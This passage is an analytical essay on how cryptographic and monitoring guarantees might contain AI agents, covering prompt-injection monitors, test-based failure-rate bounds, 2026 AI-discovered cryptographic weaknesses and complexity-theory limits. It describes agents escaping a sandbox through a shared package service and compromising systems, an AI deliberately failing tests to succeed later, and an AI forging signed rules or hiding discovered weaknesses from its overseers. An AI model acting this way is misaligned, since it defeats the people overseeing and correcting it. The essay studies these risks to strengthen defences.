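Conventional assumptions are enough when the claim isn't about the model's behavior. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) studies services that pass users' requests on to language models. It proves limits on what a malicious host can do, assuming that the host cannot forge the hardware's signed statements, interfere with the protected program or break the encrypted connection. These limits don't cover the model's answers, which could be harmful even if the connection is secure.

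### A trusted monitor with a limited channel

Many designs from 2026 assume nothing about the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes treating the model as untrusted and using a reference monitor to check every action against a policy, much like the rule module in Section 2. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) also assumes the attacker knows the agent's entire source code.

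*Trident* (2026) uses this approach against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page an agent will read. One model plans the agent's actions but never receives untrusted text. A second reads the text but can't act, and a third writes the rules for the task without access to the text. The planner can send the reading model questions with a fixed set of possible answers. The monitor counts each answer against a budget of bits, and a yes-or-no answer uses one bit. A separate budget covers signals the attacker can trigger, such as failed queries.

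If the two budgets add up to 10 bits, the attacker can choose among at most 2^10, or 1,024, observable courses of action, provided the trusted inputs and the models' randomness stay fixed. The limit comes from counting, so more computation doesn't help the attacker exceed it. The proof, which has been checked in Lean, does not depend on any of the three models behaving well.

However, the number of possible outcomes doesn't measure how harmful they are. With one bit, an attacker can decide whether the agent makes a payment. Only the policies limit the damage. In one example, the agent is allowed to pay up to $5,000 to one of three approved vendors. An email could still make it overpay one of them, because no trusted record contains the correct amount. Even without an attacker, a hostile planner could do anything that the policies and the user's approvals allow.

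The guarantee also assumes that the monitor is correct, the tools work as specified and the administrator's policy is sound. In tests with four models, Trident completed 54% to 74% of tasks while under attack. When a person reviewed certain actions, none of the tested attacks succeeded.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident at OpenAI that shows how a monitored boundary can fail. The company was running agents in separate sandboxes with some safeguards disabled. The sandboxes blocked direct connections, but a shared service for downloading software packages could make connections on the agents' behalf. The agents used this service to communicate with each other and reach the internet. Without direction from an outside attacker, they then compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

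### Access control and a reference agent

A monitor can also take away an agent's tools before the agent reads anything dangerous. Suppose Alice asks an agent to summarize an email. The agent looks up her account number and then reads the email, which contains an instruction to send that number to an attacker's website. If the agent can still fetch web pages, it may obey.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent that may obey instructions in untrusted content with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys them. The real agent is relatively secure if an attacker can't use it to tell apart any two secrets that the reference agent would keep indistinguishable. Dongol proved in Isabelle that an agent is relatively secure if, when it first reads untrusted content, it permanently loses access to every tool an injected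 instruction could call.

This theorem needs no hardness assumption and no general definition of acceptable behavior. It covers every model that makes one call per injected instruction and obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. It excludes models that decide when to obey based on a secret or the monitor's responses, as an intelligent hostile model might well do. The theorem also requires seven assumptions about the deployment, including that the model can reach its tools only through the monitor.

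Relative security can be a weak standard. A monitor that denies every call meets it, because the reference agent can't do anything either. Suppose the plan lets an outsider guess a four-digit PIN and learn whether the guess is right. A system that let an injection reveal the whole PIN would still count as secure, since for any two PINs the plan allows a guess whose result distinguishes them.

Someone also has to decide which tools each task needs. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent asked to comment on an issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent should be able only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions have to change while untrusted text may already be influencing the model. A rule such as "do not share sensitive data" is even harder to enforce, because a monitor needs a formal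 definition of "sensitive".

### Measured and negligible failure rates

The remaining candidate is a statistical bound, where developers test a model many times and assume it will fail no more often in use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures by multiplying the measured rate by the number of queries. At one failure per million actions, 100 million actions produce about 100 failures.

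| Failure probability per action | Expected failures in 100 million actions | Failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | about 3 million |
| 2^-128 | about 3 × 10^-31 | about 10^39 |

The last column is based on the chance that a model passes n tests in a row. If it fails each test independently with probability r, that chance is (1 − r)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/r. Testing therefore can't establish a failure rate anywhere near 2^-128. A cryptographic proof can, because it derives the probability from the number of possible keys or from a hardness assumption. At that rate, the forger in Section 3, making a billion attempts a second for a million years, would almost certainly fail.

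Even a perfect test record leaves room for many failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 runs per model typically turn up no failures, but warns that "zero is not a rate". By the calculation above, the true failure rate could still be about one in 670 runs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), some models made no errors on certain types of mathematics problem, yet the upper limit on their failure rate was 5.3 per million, which would allow 530 failures in 100 million actions.

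These figures, measured on randomly chosen inputs, also assume that the inputs in use resemble those in the tests. An adversary can search for the one input in a million that makes the model fail and then send it every time. In cryptography, the probability of failure comes from a secret key that the honest side draws at random, so choosing the message doesn't help the adversary.

Cryptographers can also make an attack less likely to succeed by lengthening the key. A trained model has no such security parameter, so the definition of "negligible" in Section 1 doesn't apply to it. Developers can make a model larger or train it longer, but no theorem shows that its failure rate will fall at any particular speed.

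VentureBeat reported results that Anthropic published in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, a prompt injection attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of the 200 would almost always have succeeded, so some cases were evidently much harder to attack than others. Later models did better, and in June Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest score yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, but this too was a measured rate.

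An agent that gets many attempts at a task with several steps is harder to assess. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps. Testers start the agent at each step ten times, and it fails all 40 tests. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, testers can be 97.5% confident that its chance of finishing within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that limit for only 10 attempts.

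Both figures assume that, whatever has happened before, the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in use than it was in testing. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the tests do not check it. An average success rate isn't enough either, because attempts in the same campaign may not be independent. Suppose an agent passes each of two steps 1% of the time. If the attempts are independent, it passes both in two attempts once in 10,000 campaigns. If a single hidden factor decides whether every attempt in a campaign succeeds, it passes both once in 100.

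An AI with complete knowledge of the system would know whether it was being tested. It could fail every test on purpose and succeed later, which would violate the transport assumption in a way the test record could not reveal.

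## Weaknesses in cryptography found by AI in 2026

A signature scheme can have a failure rate near 2^-128, which is too low for any amount of testing to establish for an AI model. But the scheme achieves that rate only if some mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers assume. The main evidence for this assumption is that able people have long tried and failed to solve the problem. In 2026, AI models found better attacks on problems that experts had studied for years. These models had limited computation and insight, so they were far weaker than the unlimited adversaries in Section 1.

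### HAWK

HAWK is a lattice-based signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US cryptographic standards, was considering it for adoption. According to The Hacker News (2026), nine candidates reached the third round of NIST's selection process in May 2026, and HAWK was the only one of them based on lattices.

Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of a HAWK key. Experts had already reviewed the scheme for two years. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs to find the attack. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no one's data at risk.

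Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, so halving it reduces an attacker's work to its square root. If the best attack on a key took 2^128 steps, it would then take 2^64. The machine in Section 1 that performs 10^18 steps a second would need about 18 seconds instead of ten trillion years. Larger keys could make up for the loss, but they would make the scheme slower and its signatures longer.

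Two cryptographers, Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, had already identified a possible line of attack. They said it didn't affect HAWK because it lacked one necessary piece, which Mythos Preview later found.

People have broken late-stage candidates without AI. In 2022 Ward Beullens showed that a weekend on a laptop was enough to recover a key for Rainbow, a finalist in an earlier NIST competition. A few months later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, another candidate, in about an hour on a single processor core. Both schemes had been under public review for years.

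### Factoring records

Researchers track progress on factoring, the problem behind RSA, with a series of challenge numbers. RSA-250, which has 829 bits, was factored in 2020. In September 2026, PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* reported that two larger numbers had been factored, RSA-260, which has 260 decimal digits (862 bits), and RSA-896, which has 896 bits.

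The formula in Section 1 gives a rough estimate of how much more work larger keys take to break. With the best published method, factoring an 896-bit number takes about 7 times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one. Compared with the 896-bit number, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work and a 2,048-bit number about 35 billion times as much. Anyone still using 1,024-bit keys should replace them, but ordinary 2,048-bit RSA keys are far too large to factor with this method. A fundamentally faster method would change these ratios.

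### A quantum attack on structured lattices

On November 30 Anthropic published four papers about lattice problems, the family that includes learning with errors (Section 4). NIST has based two of its main standards designed to resist quantum computers on such problems: ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures.

Both standards use structured lattices, which make keys much shorter. The smallest version of ML-KEM uses a 512 × 512 table of numbers. Without structure, a computer would have to choose all 262,144 numbers at random. ML-KEM divides the table into four 256 × 256 blocks, and the first row of each block determines the other rows, so 1,024 random numbers are enough.

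The structure also gives an attacker a pattern to exploit. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks until now have essentially ignored this structure and treated the lattices as generic. Anthropic's most prominent result is a quantum algorithm that uses the structure to solve certain problems in quasi-polynomial time.

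Quasi-polynomial time lies between polynomial and exponential time. If n is the size of a block, an exponential attack might take 2^n steps, and a quasi-polynomial one might take n^(c · log₂ n), where c is a constant. The table below uses c = 20, chosen only for illustration.

| Block size n | Exponential attack | Quasi-polynomial attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 steps | 2^1,280 steps |
| 4,096 | 2^4,096 steps | 2^2,880 steps |
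| 65,536 | 2^65,536 steps | 2^5,120 steps |

The quasi-polynomial attack is much faster than the older attack when the blocks are large, but much slower at size 256, which ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. The stronger versions of both schemes add more blocks of that size instead of enlarging them, and the extra blocks also slow the quasi-polynomial attack.

Anthropic had shared its results on November 16 with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new group of cryptographers. The group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations to break the smallest versions of both standards. ML-KEM's designers intended its smallest version to be about as hard to break as AES-128, so the new attack is more than 2^800 times slower than the old ones. It would also need a large quantum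 computer, which nobody has built.

The group expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will matter at the sizes used in practice. The improvements might affect homomorphic encryption before they affect ML-KEM, because the schemes in Section 4 often use a single block with n = 32,768 or more. Christiano's box could use unstructured lattices instead, but encrypted computation would then be even slower.

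A more dramatic claim had failed in August. Daniel Simon announced a quantum algorithm that would solve lattice problems in polynomial time. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that three other researchers soon proved that no repair to its analysis could make the algorithm work.

### Why confidence in unstructured lattices rose

Anthropic reported no improvement in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, structured or not. Other results in the papers strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group regards these findings together as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure.

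A theorem about a cryptographic assumption remains true however capable the next model is, but it usually relates one unproved assumption to another. A failed search for an attack shows only that a particular model found nothing with a particular amount of effort. The group therefore asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they failed to break, and how much effort they spent on each.

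The group also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. These attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that some problems in NP require exponential time. Many theorists had relied on that conjecture.

### The December disclosures

On December 2 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators and suppliers of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant cryptography. The agency explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). It added that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. The NSA named neither the companies nor the algorithms (Sabin, 2026, *NSA urges immediate shift to safer,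 new encryption*).

The same day, US agencies said in a separate statement that the discoveries were not "an immediate and widespread threat". British officials confirmed the discovery and also saw no immediate danger. But Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said he had been briefed, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged organizations to adopt the new standards as soon as possible.

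Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and they plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027.

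Two companies found such weaknesses separately within a few months, so the discoveries probably didn't depend on luck. The companies point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

### Which algorithms the evidence points to

Outsiders have tried to infer which algorithms are affected from the NSA's technical advice. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. The agency asks operators to look for several older methods, including Ed25519 and every elliptic curve except two larger ones. It accepts RSA with 3,072-bit keys and the 384-bit curve P-384 as stopgaps.

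Valsorda also infers that the new attack runs on ordinary computers, because a better quantum algorithm would be a significant threat only if quantum hardware had improved greatly, and the NSA mentioned no such progress. An attack that runs on ordinary computers can begin as soon as someone finds it and can pay for the computation, without giving defenders the time they would have if the attacker first needed a large quantum computer.

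Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure and thinks the public wording can't settle the matter. Earlier NSA advice had also named P-384 and RSA keys of 3,072 bits or more, so the list could look the same even if nobody had found a new attack on smaller curves. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) reports a consensus that P-256, a common 256-bit curve, has lost significant strength, but adds that no public paper describes the weakness.

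The list is better evidence about RSA, because the NSA would hardly recommend RSA for new systems, even temporarily, if it knew of a practical way to factor 3,072-bit numbers. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin likewise infers that AI has made no progress on factoring, or has perhaps proved that it is hard. Faisal states in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026) that the companies did not break 2,048-bit RSA.

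The uncertainty affects the Governable AI design in Section 2. If Valsorda is right, a controller that relied on Ed25519, or on ECDSA with a 256-bit curve, might accept rules that an AI had itself signed. The same controller with RSA-3072 would be safe for now.

### The request to stop looking

The NSA also asked AI companies to pause their research on cryptography. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did so, according to a Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Reuters' anonymous sources said Anthropic had held back such work since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, is less certain that every company complied, and reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

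OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that might break cryptography, according to a report in The Information that int08h quotes. The restricted fields included factoring, lattice problems and discrete logarithms, the kind of problem behind elliptic-curve schemes.

The NSA is considering stricter rules that might require security clearances for sensitive work, limit what commercial users can do and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would become formal requirements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions. The security expert Christopher Soghoian said there was no way to maintain a monopoly over math and predicted that foreign companies would do the research instead.

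Secrecy also weakens the evidence for hardness assumptions. People believed a problem was hard partly because nobody had published a fast way to solve it, but this is weaker evidence if companies may have found one and agreed not to publish it. On November 28, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) noted that AI had recently produced published proofs in other fields but not in cryptography. Cook considered this only weak evidence of hidden results, because an attack needs a new idea and not just a proof of something mathematicians already believe. The joint statement a week later confirmed that hidden results existed.

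### Insight as part of the threat model

A better algorithm doesn't invalidate a reduction, but it can make the guarantee useless. In Section 1, a proof lost a factor of 2^30, so the hardness of a problem needing 2^128 steps guaranteed security only against attacks of fewer than 2^98 steps. If an AI found a way to solve the problem in 2^90 steps, the proof would still be correct, but it would rule out only attacks of fewer than 2^60 steps. The Section 1 machine can run 2^60 steps in about a second.

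A threat model that limits an adversary to 2^90 steps therefore limits only its computation. The hardness assumption also limits its insight, by ruling out any algorithm that could succeed within those steps. When researchers estimate hardness from the best published attack, they assume that the adversary knows nothing much better. This is reasonable for an adversary that relies on published research, but it is a poor assumption about an AI that discovers new attacks.

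The assumption also needs to specify how long it must hold. Bellovin says the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more. An adversary that records encrypted messages today can use any algorithm that anyone discovers before the secrets expire. A forged signature, however, is useful only while someone still accepts the key, so an operator who retires a signing key before anyone discovers an attack is safe from it.

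### Comparing the assumptions

Cook explains the relative risks with a remark by the mathematician Ian Cassels, who called cryptography a mixture of mathematics and muddle. RSA, elliptic curves and lattices have a lot of mathematical structure, which an attacker with a new idea might exploit. Ciphers such as AES and hash functions such as SHA-256 mix bits in ways that leave much less structure. Cook says few people believe quantum computers or mathematical breakthroughs threaten them.

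Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, makes a similar case for hash-based cryptography, though he has a commercial interest in it as head of StarkWare, a company built on hash-based proofs. Hash functions can fail too. Researchers found practical collisions in two that had been widely used, MD5 in 2004 and SHA-1 in 2017.

| Problem or method | Where people use it | Effect of a large quantum computer | Evidence from 2026 |
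|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring | RSA | Breaks it with Shor's algorithm | Records reached 896 bits, and the NSA still accepts 3,072-bit keys |
| Elliptic curves | Ed25519, ECDSA | Breaks them with Shor's algorithm | Valsorda infers a weakness in 256-bit curves, but Hurst is unsure |
| Structured lattices | ML-KEM, ML-DSA, most homomorphic encryption | Makes the new attack possible, but far too slow at the standards' sizes | HAWK lost half its strength, but the standards kept theirs |
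| Unstructured lattices | Less efficient alternatives to ML-KEM | No fast attack known | Anthropic found no better attack and strengthened the theory |
| Hash functions | File fingerprints, hash-based signatures | Speeds up searches, but far less than Shor's algorithm speeds up factoring | Cook and Ben-Sasson expect little exposure |
| Symmetric ciphers | AES | Cuts the search for a 256-bit key to about 2^128 steps | Cook expects little exposure |

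Every widely used public-key encryption scheme relies on structure to let the key holder decrypt, so designers can't just avoid it. Signatures need less structure, because designers can build them from hash functions alone.

### Two readings of the year

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) welcomes the discoveries. It argues that confidence should come from systems surviving rigorous attacks and changing in response, and that AI may even help find fundamental limits on what it takes to break a system. It supports careful disclosure but warns that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, which depends on confidence in lattice-based cryptography.

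HAWK supports this view. Researchers found the weakness before anyone depended on the scheme, and its designers withdrew it.

Pimpale is more pessimistic and warns that AI-powered mathematics might break public-key encryption altogether. Nothing published in 2026 does that, but the repeated discoveries make it harder to assume that the best known attack is close to the best possible one. Cook sees no reason why lattices should be immune to new mathematics.

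Goldwasser's argument is strong when defenders can test their schemes with attackers at least as good as their opponents, and have enough time to act on what those attackers find. Both conditions may fail when the opponent is the AI the cryptography is supposed to contain. If that AI is the best mathematician available, its overseers can test a scheme only with weaker models or with the AI itself, which could hide what it finds. A scheme that passed every such test might still have a weakness the AI could exploit.

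### Hybrids, larger keys and replaceable algorithms

A hybrid combines two schemes based on different problems, so that an attacker has to break both. To set up an encrypted connection, two computers can agree on one secret with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, then hash the two together to make the key. A controller can also require two signatures from different schemes on every rule file. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends hybrids, and Valsorda notes that the NSA, which used to advise against them, now accepts one.

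Hybrids work best when the two schemes are unlikely to fail together. The schemes' failures may not be independent, as with the two checkers in Section 4, because a better mathematician is more likely to break either one. The most widely available hybrid pairs ML-KEM with X25519, a 256-bit curve. If Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves, that hybrid already depends mostly on ML-KEM.

Larger keys help against some discoveries but not others. If an attack halves a key's strength, doubling the original strength restores it. Under the quasi-polynomial formula above, doubling the exponent at n = 65,536 would require blocks about 100 times as large. If an attack runs in polynomial time with a small exponent, no practical key is large enough. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends using the highest security level each application can support.

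The remaining remedy is to make algorithms easy to replace, which is called cryptographic agility. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes agility as a better measure of readiness than faith in any one algorithm. The US government had already ordered a faster transition to post-quantum cryptography in June (Vought, 2026, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). American and British authorities aim to finish upgrading by the start of 2031 (ABC News, 2026, *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses*).

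Such transitions are slow. Hurst gives the example of DNSSEC, a system for signing internet address records, which US agencies were supposed to adopt by December 2009. Almost 17 years later, some federal domains still have no signatures. Some devices check software updates with an algorithm built into the hardware, so changing the algorithm means replacing the circuit board.

Replacing an algorithm is especially risky for a controller that guards against an AI, because the controller relies on a signature to check that the order to change algorithms is genuine. If the AI can already forge the old signatures, it can send its own order and install a key it controls. Adding a new key doesn't prevent this until the controller stops accepting the old one. Hurst makes the same point about the certificates that identify websites. The operators therefore have to complete the change before the AI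 can exploit the weakness, and they may not know when that will be.

Hash-based signatures, which NIST standardized in 2024, would reduce this risk for the controller in Section 2. They are at least 7,856 bytes long, compared with 64 for Ed25519, but the extra size hardly matters for a rule file that officials rarely change. The design already depends on a secure hash function, so using the same function for signatures would avoid further assumptions about factoring, elliptic curves or lattices.

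## The proof that VP ≠ VNP and the search for proved hardness

A controller that replaces one signature scheme with another, as Section 8 recommends, still depends on a problem that nobody has proved hard. A proof would be much better protection against an AI with unlimited insight, because a theorem that every algorithm for some problem takes at least 2^128 steps would also cover the algorithms no human has thought of.

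Mathematicians have few theorems of this kind. In November 2026, AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI proved one of them, VP ≠ VNP, which researchers had wanted to prove since Leslie Valiant conjectured it in 1979.

### The permanent and the determinant

The conjecture compares two ways of turning a square table of numbers, or matrix, into a single number. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) uses the matrix with 1 and 2 in its top row and 3 and 4 in its bottom row:

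determinant = 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2

permanent = 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10

In a larger matrix, each way of picking one entry from every row without using any column twice gives a product of the picked entries. The permanent is the sum of all these products. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them.

For a 30 × 30 matrix, the number of products has 33 digits. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes about 810,000 additions and multiplications. A standard method for the permanent takes about 970 billion, and with every known method the work roughly doubles with each extra row.

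An algebraic circuit starts with variables, such as the entries of a matrix, and constants. It then adds and multiplies, and can reuse earlier results. VP contains the families of polynomials that such circuits can compute in a polynomial number of steps, if their degree is also polynomial. VNP contains sums of exponentially many values of those polynomials. The permanent is among the hardest members of VNP, so VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent has no polynomial-size circuit.

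Aaronson reports that Anthropic's proof gives a minimum circuit size of exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) for an n × n matrix, and OpenAI's gives exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)). The symbol Ω means "at least some constant times". If that constant is 1 and the logarithms and exponentials use base 2, Anthropic's bound is n^2 at n = 256, n^3 at n = 2^27 and n^4 at n = 2^64. The exponent eventually passes every fixed number, which rules out circuits of polynomial size, but it grows very slowly. A 256 × 256 matrix has n^2 entries, so at that size the bound requires only one step per entry.

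Both bounds for the permanent exclude fields of characteristic 2, meaning number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0, such as Section 4's single-bit arithmetic. Adding and subtracting are the same in these fields, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. In the 2 × 2 example, −2 and 10 both become 0. Anthropic's paper covers this case with a different polynomial, which adds up the round trips that visit every point of a network once. According to Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, the paper proves the same bound for that polynomial over every field.

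### Why no cipher becomes safer

An algebraic circuit is much more restricted than a computer. It can't compare two numbers or look at their digits, and it has to produce the right polynomial, not just the right answers for the inputs that matter. For example, x^2 and x are different polynomials, but they agree when x is 0 or 1, so a program that attacks a cipher can treat them as the same. An attack could therefore use shortcuts that the theorem doesn't rule out.

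The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example of this difference in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Deciding whether any input makes a simple logic circuit output "true" is among the hardest problems in NP. The algebraic counterpart, deciding whether a circuit in VP computes a nonzero polynomial, is easy. A nonzero polynomial of moderate degree rarely equals 0 at a random point, so testing a few random points is enough.

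Computing the permanent is also a counting problem, while an attacker only needs to find one solution. Suppose each row of a matrix is a worker and each column a job, with a 1 wherever the worker can do the job and a 0 elsewhere. The permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job. Computers can quickly find one such assignment, but Valiant proved that counting them is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. Even a proof that ordinary computers can't calculate the permanent quickly would leave open whether they can find keys quickly.

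P versus NP therefore remains open. Naru News explains that the circuit form of P ≠ NP implies VP ≠ VNP, although for some number systems the argument needs a further conjecture, and that the converse is not known. The new theorem confirms a prediction of P ≠ NP, which is evidence but not proof. Aaronson raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%.

### From the worst case to typical cases

Both theorems concern the worst case. They show that no small circuit gives the right answer for every matrix, but a cipher needs typical cases to be hard (Section 1). For most problems, nobody knows how to show that hardness in the worst case implies hardness in typical cases.

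The permanent is an exception. In 1991 Richard Lipton pointed out that anyone who could compute it for nearly all matrices could compute it for every matrix. Take the matrix A from the example, with all arithmetic modulo 101, and pick a random matrix R, say with rows (5, 1) and (2, 7). The solver then finds the permanents of three other matrices:

| Matrix | Rows | Permanent modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|
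| A + R | (6, 3) and (5, 11) | 81 |
| A + 2R | (11, 4) and (7, 18) | 24 |
| A + 3R | (16, 5) and (9, 25) | 41 |

The permanent of A + tR is a quadratic polynomial in t, so these three values determine its value at t = 0, which is the permanent of A. That value is 3 × 81 − 3 × 24 + 41 = 212, or 10 modulo 101. Each of the three matrices is completely random on its own, so if the solver fails on 1% of matrices, this method still gives the right answer at least 97% of the time, even if the solver always fails on A. An n × n matrix needs n + 1 values instead of three.

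If the permanent is hard for ordinary computers in the worst case, it is also hard in typical cases. But that isn't enough for a cipher, which needs problems that are hard for everyone except the person who made them. Someone who picks a random matrix doesn't know its permanent and can't calculate it any faster than an attacker can.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds that differ in which kinds of computational hardness exist. He imagined a schoolteacher who wants to embarrass the young mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss with a problem that Gauss can't solve but whose answer the teacher can show to the class.

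| World | What is true there | What the teacher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP | Nothing, because Gauss can find any answer that the class can check |
| Heuristica | NP has hard cases, but typical cases are easy | Find a hard problem only by working about as long as Gauss needs to solve it |
| Pessiland | Typical cases can be hard, but one-way functions don't exist | Set a problem that defeats Gauss, without knowing the answer either |
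| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | Prepare a hard problem together with its answer |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Agree on a secret with a student while Gauss listens |

Gauss is a good stand-in for an AI with unlimited insight and limited computation. Nobody has proved which of Impagliazzo's five worlds we live in, and a proof that P ≠ NP would rule out only Algorithmica.

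Section 3's pads and authentication codes work in all five worlds. Minicrypt also allows short-key ciphers and public-key signatures. John Rompel proved in 1990 that one-way functions are enough to build signatures. A controller that checks signed rules could work in Minicrypt, but Christiano's encrypted box could not, because the kind of homomorphic scheme he needs can be turned into public-key encryption, which Minicrypt lacks.

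Ralph Merkle's puzzles from the 1970s show how close Minicrypt comes to public-key encryption. The sender publishes a million puzzles, each of which contains a serial number and a key and takes a million steps to solve. The receiver solves one at random and announces its serial number, and the sender looks up the matching key. Each party does about a million steps of work. An eavesdropper doesn't know which puzzle contains that number and has to solve half of them on average, which takes 500 billion steps.

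An AI with 500,000 times as much computing power as the sender would overcome this advantage. In 1989 Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich proved that methods that use a one-way function only as a black box can give at most a polynomial advantage. Boaz Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody later showed that Merkle's squared advantage is essentially the best such methods can do. A method that exploits the inner workings of a particular function might do better, and today's public-key schemes all depend on special structure (Section 8).

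### Asymptotic theorems and fixed keys

Even a proof that we live in Cryptomania might not protect a 256-bit key. Suppose someone proved that breaking a scheme with an n-bit key always takes at least 2^(n/1,000) steps. This bound grows exponentially, but at n = 256 it guarantees only about one step. To guarantee 2^128 steps, the key would have to be 128,000 bits (16 kilobytes) long. A controller could use a key that long, but it can calculate the length only because this imaginary theorem includes the constant 1,000, and many real theorems leave the constant unspecified.

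The Exponential Time Hypothesis shows the same gap from the attacker's side. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for n variables to satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. The hypothesis was that the work grows exponentially with n, which Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes as a claim about worst-case time. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, and so did Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), where the exponent o(n) grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found Anthropic's core algorithm without human input.

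The refutation didn't speed up an attack on any actual key, even though an attacker can write the search for a key as a 3-SAT problem. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that its algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

Theorems about ordinary circuits are much further from what cryptography needs. In 2022 Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang set a record by proving that a particular function of n bits needs circuits of about 3.1n gates. For 256 bits that is roughly 800 gates, while a cipher should withstand attacks of around 2^128 steps.

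### How strong ciphers obstruct proofs

In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found a reason why such proofs are so difficult. Many successful proofs about weaker kinds of circuit identify a property that makes a function complicated. Razborov and Rudich called a proof natural if its property meets three conditions:

1. A computer can test for the property in time polynomial in the size of the function's full table of outputs.
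2. A noticeable share of all possible functions have the property.
3. No function with a small circuit has it.

Suppose we run a cipher with a 128-bit key on all 2^20 possible 20-bit inputs, padded with zeros, and record one output bit for each. This gives a table of about a million bits. If the number of steps in the test is the square of the table's size, the test finishes in 2^40 steps.

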